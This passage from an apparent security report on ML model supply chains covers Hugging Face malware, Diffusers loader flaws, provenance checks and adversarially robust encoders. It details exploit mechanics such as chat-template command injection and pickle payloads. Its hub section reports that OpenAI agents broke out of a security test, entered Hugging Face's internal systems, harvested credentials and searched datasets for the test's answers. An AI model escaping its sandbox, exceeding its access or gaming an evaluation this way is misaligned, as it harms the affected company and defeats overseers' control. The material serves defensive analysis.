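ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an attack of this kind that JFrog, a software security company, found on 24 November. An attacker used an AI agent to build a fake language model whose Python files ran before the library read any weights and collected passwords and access keys. The model also included harmful pickles, which PyTorch's default setting would have blocked. Five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and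 the hub gave no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day. JFrog found no victims, although the agent had leaked its own keys during a test.

An attacker can also hide a program after the last table of weights in a GGUF file, because common loaders ignore any data there. GGUF is a popular format for running language models on personal computers. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found two models with a Windows program hidden this way. The program could not start by itself. A chat template is a short program that arranges a conversation into the text a language model receives. The attacker uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November and rewrote their chat templates on 26 November, according to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. The new templates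 made the models begin every reply with a command that would unpack and start the hidden program if the user ran it.

Safetensors does not allow extra data at the end of the file, but models in that format can have chat templates too, as analysts at Spectrum Security point out in a Hong Kong news report (黃, 2026, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*). An image classifier built on CLIP has no chat template, but a chatbot such as LLaVA does. No file format can reveal a backdoor in the weights, because backdoored weights are ordinary numbers.

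### The loader library

Users who leave `trust_remote_code` off rely on the library to block a repository's custom code. Before version 0.38.0, Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio generators, sometimes failed to do so. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) traces the failures to a single design mistake. Diffusers checked for custom code while downloading a repository, but loaded the code in a later step without checking again. Any code that the check missed and the later step found would run without the user's permission.

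The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists three flaws of this kind, each with a CVE number and a severity score out of 10:

- CVE-2026-44827 (8.8): If the user did not specify any custom code, the later step turned Python's empty value, None, into text and looked for a file called None.py. The check did not look for that file, so an attacker could put code in it.
- CVE-2026-45804 (7.5): The library fetched the configuration file in one request and the rest of the repository in another. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could pass the check with a harmless configuration and then supply a harmful one.
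- CVE-2026-44513 (8.8): If the user combined a model from one repository with code from another, the check searched only the model's repository. If the user loaded a model from a folder on their own computer, the library skipped the download step and the check with it.

The flaw in loading from a folder also affected cautious deployers, who may keep their own copies of models they have approved. Python files in those copies could run unchecked, as could code that the user named in a hub repository.

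The flaw that depends on timing is harder to exploit. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds between the two requests, and the attack works only when the files are not yet stored on the victim's machine. Suppose a repository has 100,000 such downloads a day, spread evenly. On average,

100,000 × 0.3 / 86,400 ≈ 0.35

downloads are in the gap at any moment, so an attacker would catch about one victim for every three changes to the repository. But the attacker would first need control of a repository that popular.

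Zaban and Shani reported the None.py and timing flaws to Hugging Face on 19 March 2026. Another researcher, known as Vancir, reported the cases under the remaining CVE number. The corrected version of Diffusers, which checks for permission at the point where the code loads, came out on 30 April according to Zaban and Shani, or 1 May according to *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026). The maintainers advised users who could not update immediately to check local folders for unexpected Python files (The Hacker News, 2026). Zaban and Shani published their full analysis on 27 July, almost three months after the fix. The catalogue's entry for the timing flaw, as reproduced by GCVE (2026), lists a proof of concept but no known attacks.

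The diet app does not generate pictures, so it would not need Diffusers. It would more likely load CLIP with Transformers, another Hugging Face library, in which Zaban and Shani found a similar flaw. Transformers records which version of a repository it is loading, but some of its functions did not use that record when they fetched the custom code. An attacker could replace the code after the user had reviewed and allowed it, and the library would print a warning but still run the new code. Hugging Face has acknowledged the flaw, but Zaban and Shani do not mention a fix. The flaw affects only users who allow custom code, which the standard version of CLIP does not need.

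### The hub

An attacker who controls the hub's systems could replace the files under a genuine name. A deployer who checks the name and insists on a safe format could then still download a tampered model.

In July 2026, intruders gained access to part of Hugging Face's internal systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how they used a malicious dataset to exploit two faults in the software that processes datasets on the hub. This let them run code on one of the company's machines. From there they collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal computer clusters. Zaban and Shani point out that the software had the same underlying weakness as Diffusers, because it treated files as passive data when they could contain code.

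Hugging Face confirmed that the intruders had reached "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. On 27 July, it published a more detailed timeline. The part that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), one of the credentials involved was shared and had full administrator rights.

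The intruders were AI agents run by OpenAI, which announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the agents had broken out of a security test and were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

Hugging Face verified that its software packages and container images were clean, but for public models, datasets and hosted apps it stated only that it had found no evidence of tampering. It did not say how many model files it had examined or what it had compared them with. Tampering is unlikely, because altering public models would not have helped the agents find the answers. By late November, the company had not updated its statement, which described its assessment of customer and partner data as incomplete. A deployer who had recorded a model file's fingerprint before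 July could check that file independently, as the next section explains.

Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens, which let programs act on behalf of an account. An attacker who steals a publisher's token may be able to upload a harmful file through the publisher's account without breaking into the hub. Gu and colleagues mention an earlier flaw with a similar effect. It was in an official Hugging Face app for converting models, and it let attackers impersonate the bot that carried out the conversions.

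### How many repositories are malicious

Several large scans have looked for harmful uploads. Düzgün covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub on 26 November 2026. *Canary*, a separate audit, examined chat templates in GGUF models, and Gu and colleagues scanned apps on Hugging Face and two other platforms. The Next Web (2026) reports the largest count, which comes from Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face.

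| Scan | What it examined | What it found | Rate | What it could not detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Düzgün | 226,310 repositories with GGUF files | 5 malicious models | 1 in 45,000 | Harmful pickles and Python files, backdoored weights |
| *Canary* | 185,000 GGUF models | 24 malicious chat templates | 1 in 7,700 | Anything outside the template |
| Gu and colleagues | 972,546 hosted apps | 27 apps with hidden malicious code | 1 in 36,000 | Attacks its rules did not describe; backdoored weights |
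| Protect AI, in The Next Web | Over 4 million models | 51,700 models with unsafe or suspicious issues | About 1 in 80 | Backdoored weights |

Düzgün's scan covered 3.27 million repositories, but only 7% contained GGUF files, the format in which his scanner looks for chat-template attacks and for data after the weights. The five malicious models he found are therefore a minimum for the whole hub. CLIP and most other encoders are usually distributed in other formats, so the scan provides little evidence about them.

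*Canary* found malicious templates about six times as often as Düzgün's scan, though all five models Düzgün identified had one too. The two scans covered different sets of models, and *Canary* also counts templates that secretly change a model's answers without installing anything. Its claim of zero false positives covers only the templates it flagged, not any malicious ones it missed.

Protect AI's much higher rate is not comparable, because suspicious files are often harmless. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* explains that its scanner first flags any model that runs code while loading, then checks whether that code is malicious. It also says that Hugging Face's "Dangerous" label does not mean a model has been found to be malicious. JFrog claims to have reduced false positives by 96%, but it sells the scanner. The unit in Protect AI's count is also unclear. The hub had only about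 three million public model repositories in 2026, so "over four million models" probably includes several versions of the same model.

All these counts also go out of date quickly. JFrog's 13 repositories appeared and disappeared two days before Düzgün's scan. A few days after the scan, attackers used 3,501 hosted apps and at least 201 model repositories on the hub to post pages for fake game cheats, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (2026). Some of the model repositories were empty and the malware was on other websites, so a scanner that examines only model files would have missed it.

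Any one deployer's risk depends mostly on where it gets its models, so the average rate is a poor estimate of that risk. Düzgün's five models had 2,428 downloads in total when he published, a tiny fraction of what an established encoder such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 gets in a month. They came from two little-known accounts, and a deployer who loads an established encoder by its exact name would not have encountered them. The risk is greater for someone who tries a newly uploaded model from an unfamiliar account, especially on a machine with access to production passwords.

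Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. On that day, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available on Ollama, another site that distributes models, where it had 173 downloads. Its SHA-256 fingerprint matched that of the file Hugging Face had removed.

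## What each provenance check proves

A deployer can use a SHA-256 fingerprint, like the one that revealed the malware on Ollama, to check that an encoder has not changed, but not that it was harmless to begin with. Other provenance checks can establish who published a file, how they made it, or which earlier model it derives from.

### Pinned revisions and hashes

SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called its hash. Changing a single weight gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If two files have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical.

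A model repository on Hugging Face is a git repository, which records each saved change as a commit with its own identifier. A program normally downloads the newest version, but a deployer can pin the revision by specifying a commit's identifier. The program then requests that version even if the publisher, or someone with a stolen access token, has since uploaded another. Pinning also helps when a stranger takes over an abandoned account name. The stranger's repository would not contain the pinned commit, so the download would fail instead of delivering the wrong model.

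A pin only requests files, so the deployer still relies on the hub to send the right ones. To check them, the deployer hashes them on its own machine and compares the results with hashes it recorded earlier. Suppose the diet app's deployer had recorded the hash of CLIP's weights in June 2026, before the intrusion at Hugging Face. If it had downloaded the weights again in August and the hashes had matched, that would have shown that the hub was still sending the June file. A hash first recorded in August could not have shown this, because the intruders might already have altered the file.

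The deployer also needs a trustworthy source for the expected hash, because an attacker who controls the download page can change both the file and the hash listed there. The record should cover every file the program reads, including weights, configuration files and Python code.

Pinning a model and recording its hashes do not help a deployer who chose the wrong model at the start. Someone who does both with the fake Privacy Filter will get the same malware every time.

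### Publisher signatures

With a digital signature, a deployer can check a file against the publisher's own hashes and does not need an earlier copy. The publisher signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has defined a format for this called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes the procedure:

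1. The publisher hashes every file in the release and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file.
3. The deployer verifies the signature and checks whose it is.
4. The deployer hashes the downloaded files and compares each with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the whole check fail.

One manifest for the whole release prevents an attacker from combining signed files from different versions. Publishers can sign with ordinary company certificates, their own keys, or Sigstore, an open-source signing service (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). Sigstore issues short-lived certificates tied to an account such as an email address, so the publisher has no long-term key for an attacker to steal.

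The deployer has to specify whose signature it expects. IBM signs its Granite models, though it still describes the feature as experimental, and tells users to require the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com. A deployer who checks only that some valid signature exists gains little, because the attacker behind Open-OSS/privacy-filter could have signed that repository under their own identity.

A valid signature from the expected publisher shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. It does not show that the model is safe, and CoSAI acknowledges that signing "does not inherently guarantee model performance, fairness, or robustness". The makers of the OpenCLIP model that learned a backdoor from CC3M could have signed it in good faith, and the signature would still have been valid. A publisher who planted a backdoor on purpose could also produce a valid signature.

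A signature check cannot detect tampering that happened before signing. CoSAI warns that an insider could alter a model between training and publication, and recommends signing as early as possible. An old release with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature. An attacker who controls a download site could therefore offer it in place of the corrected release, and a deployer would notice only by checking the version.

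Some publishers sign only part of a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes attacks that change templates and metadata files while leaving the signed weights intact. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent these attacks, but the paper reports that this is rare on open hubs.

CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model is true only if deployers refuse unsigned files. Otherwise the hub can alter the weights and delete the signature, and the release will look like one its publisher never signed.

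### How many models have signatures

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF reports that the signing format has also been integrated into Kaggle, Google's hub.

The available counts for Hugging Face are older and concern a different kind of signature, in which users sign individual commits. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) examined 2.02 million commits from 2023 and found that about 1,240 were signed. Only 296 of those had valid signatures, about one in every 6,800 commits examined. Signing a commit protects only that change, and a repository can mix signed and unsigned commits.

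Schorlemmer and colleagues found that, by contrast, publishers signed 97.1% of files in 2023 on Maven Central, which distributes Java software and requires signatures. News of major attacks had no visible effect on signing in any of the four registries studied, which suggests that a hub's rules matter more than publishers' awareness of the risk. However, only 72.9% of the signatures on Maven Central were valid, and most of the failures were due to expired or missing public keys.

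### Converted copies

Many people run a quantised copy of a model, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Someone other than the original publisher usually makes this copy, and its bytes differ from the original's, so the publisher's signature does not cover it. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that signature only identifies them, and they could have added a backdoor during the conversion.

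A deployer could check a converter's work by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Of the 198 that contained model weights, none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion exactly, partly because GGUF has no field for the compiler and settings used to build the conversion program.

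These settings matter because they affect rounding. To compute a × b + c, a processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or round only once at the end. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.01 with two roundings and 0.0088 with one. Such differences can change how the program scales a block of weights, and therefore the bytes it writes.

Liu and Tsai tried to repeat the conversions in four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the 4-bit files. Once they worked out the rounding setting and, for some models, how many bits each layer used, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. They also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

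Without an exact match, a deployer would have to judge whether the differences look like tampering. Liu and Tsai found that random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could go undetected among normal rounding differences, and more careful tampering evaded their statistical test altogether. Even an exact match does not rule out a backdoor, because an untampered conversion will reproduce any backdoor in the original weights.

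These were language models, and conversions of image encoders may be easier or harder to repeat. A deployer who has the signed original can avoid the problem by converting it themselves.

### Signed training records

A publisher can also sign a record of how it made the model. For an encoder, this record might contain the settings and hashes of the training data, the training program and the finished weights. SLSA and in-toto, two frameworks for ordinary software, provide formats for such records. According to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), an SLSA record lists the system that built the file, the build instructions and parameters, and the components that went into the file.

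If the record includes the hash of the finished weights, it can reveal that somebody replaced them between training and publication. The record also helps when researchers discover a problem with a dataset. For example, after Huang and colleagues found the unintentional backdoor in CC3M, a deployer with such a record could have checked whether its encoder had used that dataset.

The record is still the signer's own account, so a dishonest publisher can sign a false one. CoSAI's remedy is for users to stop trusting a publisher they have caught lying, which doesn't protect the first victims. Stronger systems run the training on special hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which data. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) lists several such research projects, including Atlas and Laminator.

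Even a truthful record does not reveal poisoned data. A hash of 400 million image-text pairs identifies the exact dataset, but it does not show whether an attacker planted 40,000 of those pairs. To find them, the deployer would have to obtain the data and search it. Most deployers also cannot repeat the training to check the result, because they downloaded the encoder to avoid that expense.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that companies automatically reject any model without verifiable training and release claims. It is a position paper and leaves the full experimental study for later. Such a rule would probably exclude nearly every model on a public hub today.

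### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software, now have fields for models, datasets and their origins. When someone reports a flaw in an encoder, a deployer can use the list to find which of its products contain that encoder. The list does not prove that its entries are true. If a tool generates it from a hub page, the entries can only repeat what the uploader wrote there.

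Erfan and colleagues generated CycloneDX lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool they used, from the security organisation OWASP, also gives each list a completeness score out of 100. The average was 54.31, but this makes the documentation look better than it is. The score combines five categories:

| Category | Maximum points | Average share of fields present | Average points |
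|---|---|---|---|
| Required structure | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| General metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Identity and licence | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| External links | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

The points add up to 57, and penalties for missing fields lower the average to 54.31. Almost every model gets the same 28 points in the first two categories, whatever its publisher wrote. The model card category, which covers training data, limitations and safety, contributes fewer than six of a possible 30 points.

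The tool probably caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, yet the card for CLIP ViT-L/14 has one that excludes any deployed use. Similarly, nearly every list had a description, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) were more than placeholder text. A deployer who relies on a generated list could therefore miss a warning that appears on the model's page.

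Erfan and colleagues also give separate figures for 1,082 image classifiers, the group closest to image encoders. About 84% named a training dataset, more than twice the overall rate. About 20% stated technical limitations, and only 4% had a safety assessment.

### Model cards, licences and declared parents

A model card can show what the publisher claims about a model's training, purpose and weaknesses, but even a detailed card does not prove that the claims are true or that the repository is genuine. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of 66,909 Hugging Face models, found that popular models had longer cards, more code examples and more links to papers. An impostor can copy all of these. The fake Privacy Filter, for example, copied OpenAI's description.

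The table shows how many models have various kinds of documentation. The figures from *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) cover the whole hub in August 2025, except the figure on licence texts. The figures from Erfan and colleagues cover only models with more than 100 downloads.

| Documentation | Share of models | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Declared parent model | 29.6% | Jewitt and colleagues |
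| Named training datasets | 7.1% | Jewitt and colleagues |
| Named training datasets | 39.35% | Erfan and colleagues |
| Stated technical limitations | 16.74% | Erfan and colleagues |
| Stated licence | 73.14% | Erfan and colleagues |
| Full licence text, among 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence | 4.2% | Jewitt and colleagues |

The two figures for training datasets probably differ so much because the hub contains huge numbers of abandoned or experimental uploads that few people download. A model trained from scratch has no parent to declare, so the 29.6% figure for declared parents does not mean that the other 70.4% all have an undeclared parent. Uploaders enter the parent's name themselves, and they can leave it out or get it wrong.

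A licence label is similarly weak evidence. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone reuse a model, but require copies to include the licence text and copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues found both in only 3.2% of the permissively labelled models they audited. They argue that reuse without them may fall outside the licence. A label also cannot show that the uploader had the right to license the model.

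### Lineage tests

A lineage test checks a claimed parent by comparing the models themselves. The simplest version compares their weights. If u and v are the lists of weights in the same layer of two models, their cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Identical layers score 1. If the models are unrelated and their weights behave like independent random numbers with mean zero, the score will be close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n for n weights, or 0.001 for a layer with a million weights. A score of 0.9 on that layer would be 900 standard deviations above the value expected by chance, which makes a common origin almost certain.

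Common modifications leave most of this similarity in place, at least under simple assumptions:

- **Fine-tuning:** If the total change is 10% as large as the original weights and in an unrelated direction, the similarity to the parent is 1/√(1 + 0.1²) = 0.995.
- **Pruning:** If the weights follow a bell curve and someone sets the smaller half of them to zero, the similarity is about 0.96.
- **Merging:** If someone averages two fine-tuned versions of the same parent, each changed by 10% in unrelated directions, the result is even closer to the parent, at 0.998. The test will identify the common ancestor more easily than the two models that went into the merger.

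Real weights are not independent random numbers, so a tester should also score pairs of models known to be unrelated. If the suspected pair is also unrelated, it has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of 99 such pairs. This comparison controls false alarms, but how often the test misses related models depends on how someone changed the model. For example, an attacker can renumber a network's units, which rearranges the weights without changing any output. A test that does not first match up the units would then find no similarity.

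Comparing weights also fails if someone trains a new model to imitate the old one. MIMIC, the backdoor-removal method described earlier, does this, so its replacement encoder could behave much like the original without any similarity in the weights.

Behavioural tests compare both models' outputs on the same inputs. Ordinary photographs are poor inputs because large encoders tend to agree about them, even when different organisations trained the encoders separately. The noise images used in encoder inference are better because each matches a photograph under only one encoder. However, Fu and colleagues tested that method only on frozen encoders, so their results do not show how well it would recognise fine-tuned descendants.

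Documentation cannot replace either kind of test. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared the metadata and model cards of related models and found that two models derived from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than they resemble the parent.

A positive result from a lineage test shows that two models are related. It does not show which came first, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions, or that the later model is harmless. A copy of CLIP with a planted backdoor is still a descendant of CLIP, so a positive result for it would be correct.

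### Watermarks in encoders

A publisher can make its encoder easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that only the publisher knows how to find. One method puts the pattern in the weights. The publisher secretly assigns +1 or −1 to each of n weights and adds a small amount α to those with +1, subtracting it from the others. To test a suspicious model, the publisher multiplies each weight by its secret sign and adds up the results. If the weights have a standard deviation of σ, the sum for a marked model is about

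z = α√n / σ

standard deviations above the sum expected for an unmarked one. With a million weights and α equal to 1% of σ, z is 10, which chance would essentially never produce.

Pruning a random half of the weights lowers z to 7.1, as does fine-tuning that adds unrelated changes as large as the weights. Averaging the model with an unmarked version of itself halves α, so z falls to 5. The pattern is still easy to detect in all these cases, but the calculation assumes that nobody is trying to remove it. The publisher also needs access to the weights, which a company running a private service will not provide.

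Another method puts the watermark in the encoder's behaviour. Fu and colleagues mention an earlier design that uses different inputs with similar embeddings and can be verified through a service built on the encoder. Suppose the publisher has 20 secret pairs of images to which the encoder gives nearly identical embeddings within each pair. The publisher sends them to a service that sorts pictures into ten categories and gets matching answers for 12 pairs. If unrelated encoders matched 10% of the time, the probability of 12 or more matches would be about 1 in 17 million. But a classifier may put most strange images into one category. If that raised the rate of accidental matches to 50%, the probability would be 25%, and the result would prove nothing. The publisher therefore has to measure the accidental rate on services known to use other encoders.

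Most published evidence on whether watermarks survive changes to a model concerns kinds other than encoder watermarks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that watermarks meant to identify a model's output can become undetectable after quantisation, fine-tuning, merging or pruning. An encoder's watermark works differently, so it may survive these changes better or worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that making a model's identifying marks resistant to modification is an open problem.

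Watermarks mainly help publishers trace where their encoders end up. They give a deployer little evidence that an encoder is free of backdoors, because an attacker who adds one to a marked encoder may leave the watermark intact.

### Accepting an encoder from a hub

Suppose the diet app's deployer finds a version of CLIP that a small company, Foodlab, has fine-tuned on pictures of meals. The deployer wants to know whether to accept it.

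The deployer follows the link to the repository from Foodlab's own website, which also lists Foodlab's signing identity. It downloads one specific commit and records the hash of every file. The signature is valid and comes from the expected identity. However, the repository contains a Python file that is not in the signed manifest, so somebody may have added it after signing. The encoder does not need this file, so the deployer deletes it from its copy.

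Foodlab has also signed a training record, which names a collection of food pictures and includes the hash of the finished weights. This hash matches the downloaded file. The model card names CLIP ViT-L/14 as the parent. The deployer compares each layer with the original and finds similarities above 0.98 for all of them, so the claim is almost certainly true. The page has an MIT label but no licence text, so the deployer asks Foodlab to supply it. The deployer then enters the encoder, its commit and its hashes in the app's bill of materials.

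The deployer now has good evidence that it has the file Foodlab released and that this file derives from CLIP, but no evidence that Foodlab's training pictures were free of poison or that Foodlab is honest. The table shows which checks could reveal each of four failures.

| Check | Impostor repository | File altered after release | Backdoor planted by the publisher | Clean but attackable weights |
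|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned revision and hash | Only if the expected hash comes from the real publisher | Yes, if the hash dates from before the change | No | No |
| Publisher signature | Yes, if the deployer requires the real publisher's identity | Yes, for files in the manifest | No | No |
| Signed training record | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if it includes the file's hash | Only if the record is truthful and the deployer inspects the data and steps it lists | No |
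| Bill of materials | No, unless the real publisher signed it | Only if it includes trustworthy hashes | No | No |
| Model card and licence | Rarely, because an impostor can copy them | No | No | Only if the publisher reports tests with altered inputs |
| Lineage test | Only if the impostor's weights have a different origin | Only if the change is large | No | Only by showing descent from an encoder with a known weakness |
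| Encoder watermark | Only if the impostor's weights lack the mark | Only if the change damages the mark | No | No |

A backdoor planted by the publisher passes almost every check because the publisher supplies the evidence. To look for one, the deployer has to examine the encoder's behaviour with a backdoor scanner, but the scanners described earlier miss some.

The weights can also be what an honest publisher intended and still be easy to attack. The encoders that Fu and colleagues identified from outside and the CLIP encoder that Mei and colleagues used to mislead LLaVA were all clean. Foodlab's encoder may have inherited the same weakness from CLIP. The lineage test gives the deployer a reason to suspect this, but only testing the app on altered pictures of meals would show how often it gives a wrong answer.

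## Choosing an encoder and building the service around it

The deployer of the diet app cannot stop attackers from studying CLIP, but it can choose a different encoder, change its own copy, limit what customers send and receive, and prepare to switch encoders later. Each measure stops only some attacks, and several make the service worse for ordinary customers.

### Encoders trained to resist altered pictures

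Some public encoders have had extra training against small alterations. One is FARE, the version of CLIP that Mei and colleagues also used to compute attacks. Its training starts with two copies of CLIP, as *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) explains. One copy, f, stays fixed. The other, f_r, receives pictures with the most damaging alterations the trainer can find, and learns to give them the embeddings that f gives the unaltered pictures. The training minimises the average over all pictures x of

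max ‖f_r(x + δ) − f(x)‖², where δ ranges over all changes with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

This needs no labels. Because the new embeddings stay close to CLIP's, a service can replace CLIP with FARE without retraining the rest.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, measured the benefits and drawbacks by building LLaVA chatbots on several encoders. They tested every chatbot on 500 pictures from each of six datasets. Their attacker had a copy of the whole chatbot and could change each colour value by up to 8/255. The table shows average scores under their strongest attack.

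| Vision encoder | Descriptions: unaltered → attacked | Questions: unaltered → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 → 1.1 | 54.6% → 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 → 13.0 | 48.5% → 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 → 41.6 | 51.9% → 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with attacks also used in training the chatbot | 92.1 → 43.5 | 49.4% → 30.2% |

AdvXLCLIP-L is a public encoder of the same size as this CLIP model. Its makers trained it from the start on altered web pictures and their captions, without keeping its embeddings close to CLIP's. Malik and colleagues argue that staying close to CLIP's embeddings limits FARE. Replacing CLIP with AdvXLCLIP-L in a finished chatbot requires retraining the projector and language model, but the diet app would only need new embeddings and a new small classifier. Even with this encoder, the attack removed more than half of the description score.

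Newer ways of retraining CLIP have brought small gains. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports scores 1.8 points higher than FARE's for descriptions and 1.4 percentage points higher for questions, at the same ε. For classification, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 56% on unaltered pictures from 14 datasets and about 34% under an attack that could change each colour value by at most 1/255.

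Robust encoders can lose much more accuracy on specialised pictures. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) includes results for EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten categories. Ordinary CLIP classified 42.6% of the unaltered images correctly. Three robust versions got only 16% to 21% right, and 11% to 13% under attack, which is little better than guessing. Their robust training used a general collection of photographs. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* found it important to use pictures from the task itself, so a deployer with unusual pictures may have to do this training on its own data.

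Deployers of document search have fewer robust encoders to choose from. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) presents robust versions of CLIP's text encoder, but its experiments did not cover systems that answer questions from retrieved documents.

A deployer should also test candidate encoders on images with ordinary edits, since every service receives such images. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined six encoders from OpenAI and Meta and found that changes such as JPEG compression and brightness adjustments shifted their embeddings and reduced the accuracy of services built on them. The test needs no attack software. The deployer edits a few hundred of its own pictures and counts how many answers change.

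### Maintained encoders and rare ones

An old encoder can work as well as it did on release day because its weights do not degrade with age, but maintenance matters when someone finds a flaw. If the publisher signs its releases, keeps a version history, answers reports and can train a corrected version, the deployer can turn to it for a fix. Otherwise, the deployer must repair the encoder without the publisher's help or switch to another. A corrected release helps only deployers who install it. The case for choosing a maintained encoder is based on ordinary security practice.

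Choosing a rare encoder looks attractive because attackers may not have it on their list of candidates. But encoder inference takes only 50 noise images per candidate, plus ten photographs that serve for all of them. An attacker with 100 candidates would send

100 × 50 + 10 = 5,010 queries.

At 50 queries a day, that would take one account about 100 days and ten accounts about ten days. The attacker can also reuse the images against other services.

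Using a rare encoder therefore mostly delays attackers. It also helps against those who use CLIP to compute attack images and then try them on every system, since such images hardly affected Qwen-VL in Mei and colleagues' tests. But fewer researchers will have examined a rare encoder, and it may come from an unfamiliar account. Rarity is a reasonable tiebreaker between two encoders with equally good provenance, but a poor reason to accept one with worse provenance.

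### Fine-tuning, private layers and added defences

Full fine-tuning roughly halved the average damage in the EEG experiments, but good models still lost between 4 and 41 points. Adding private layers after a frozen encoder helps less, because those layers cannot separate two pictures with the same embedding. The layers do prevent an attacker from solving for h exactly.

Fine-tuning can also reduce the benefit of a robust encoder. When Malik and colleagues fine-tuned AdvXLCLIP-L along with the rest of the chatbot, the description score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1, even though they trained on altered pictures. Ordinary fine-tuning, which uses none, might do more harm. A deployer should therefore compare a frozen robust encoder with a fully fine-tuned ordinary one, rather than assume that fully fine-tuning a robust encoder gives the protection of both.

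An ordinary encoder can be made robust during fine-tuning, but the process is easy to get wrong. According to *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026), earlier work found that training at the full ε from the start gives poor results on new tasks, and that raising ε gradually avoids this.

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, from February 2026, proposes a defence called ZePAD that combines three encoders. Two are public encoders, made with different training methods, which the deployer fine-tunes on altered pictures. The deployer trains the third on its own unaltered pictures. Each encoder has its own classifier, and ZePAD gives more weight to the more confident ones. If a classifier's highest probability is m, its answer counts in proportion to

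c = m · e^{3(m − 0.5)}.

Suppose the two robust classifiers are 90% confident on an altered photograph and the third is 50% confident. Then c is 2.99 for each robust classifier and 0.5 for the third, so the third contributes 0.5 / 6.48 = 8% of the final answer.

The table compares ZePAD with a classifier on a single public encoder. Each figure is an average over eleven small encoders, and the attack used ε = 10/255.

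| Task | Unaltered pictures: single encoder → ZePAD | Altered pictures: single encoder → ZePAD |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR10) | 93.3% → 93.6% | 22.4% → 78.3% |
| Animals and vehicles (STL10) | 82.6% → 82.5% | 52.0% → 73.1% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 79.2% → 94.5% | 17.2% → 74.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 66.4% → 94.6% | 13.1% → 87.0% |

The large gains on unaltered pictures probably come from the third encoder because, unlike the single encoder, it learned from the deployer's own data. The "zero sacrifice" claim is also true only on average. One encoder lost 3.8 points on unaltered everyday objects, and one pair lost 6.3 points in another test where the attacker knew both public encoders.

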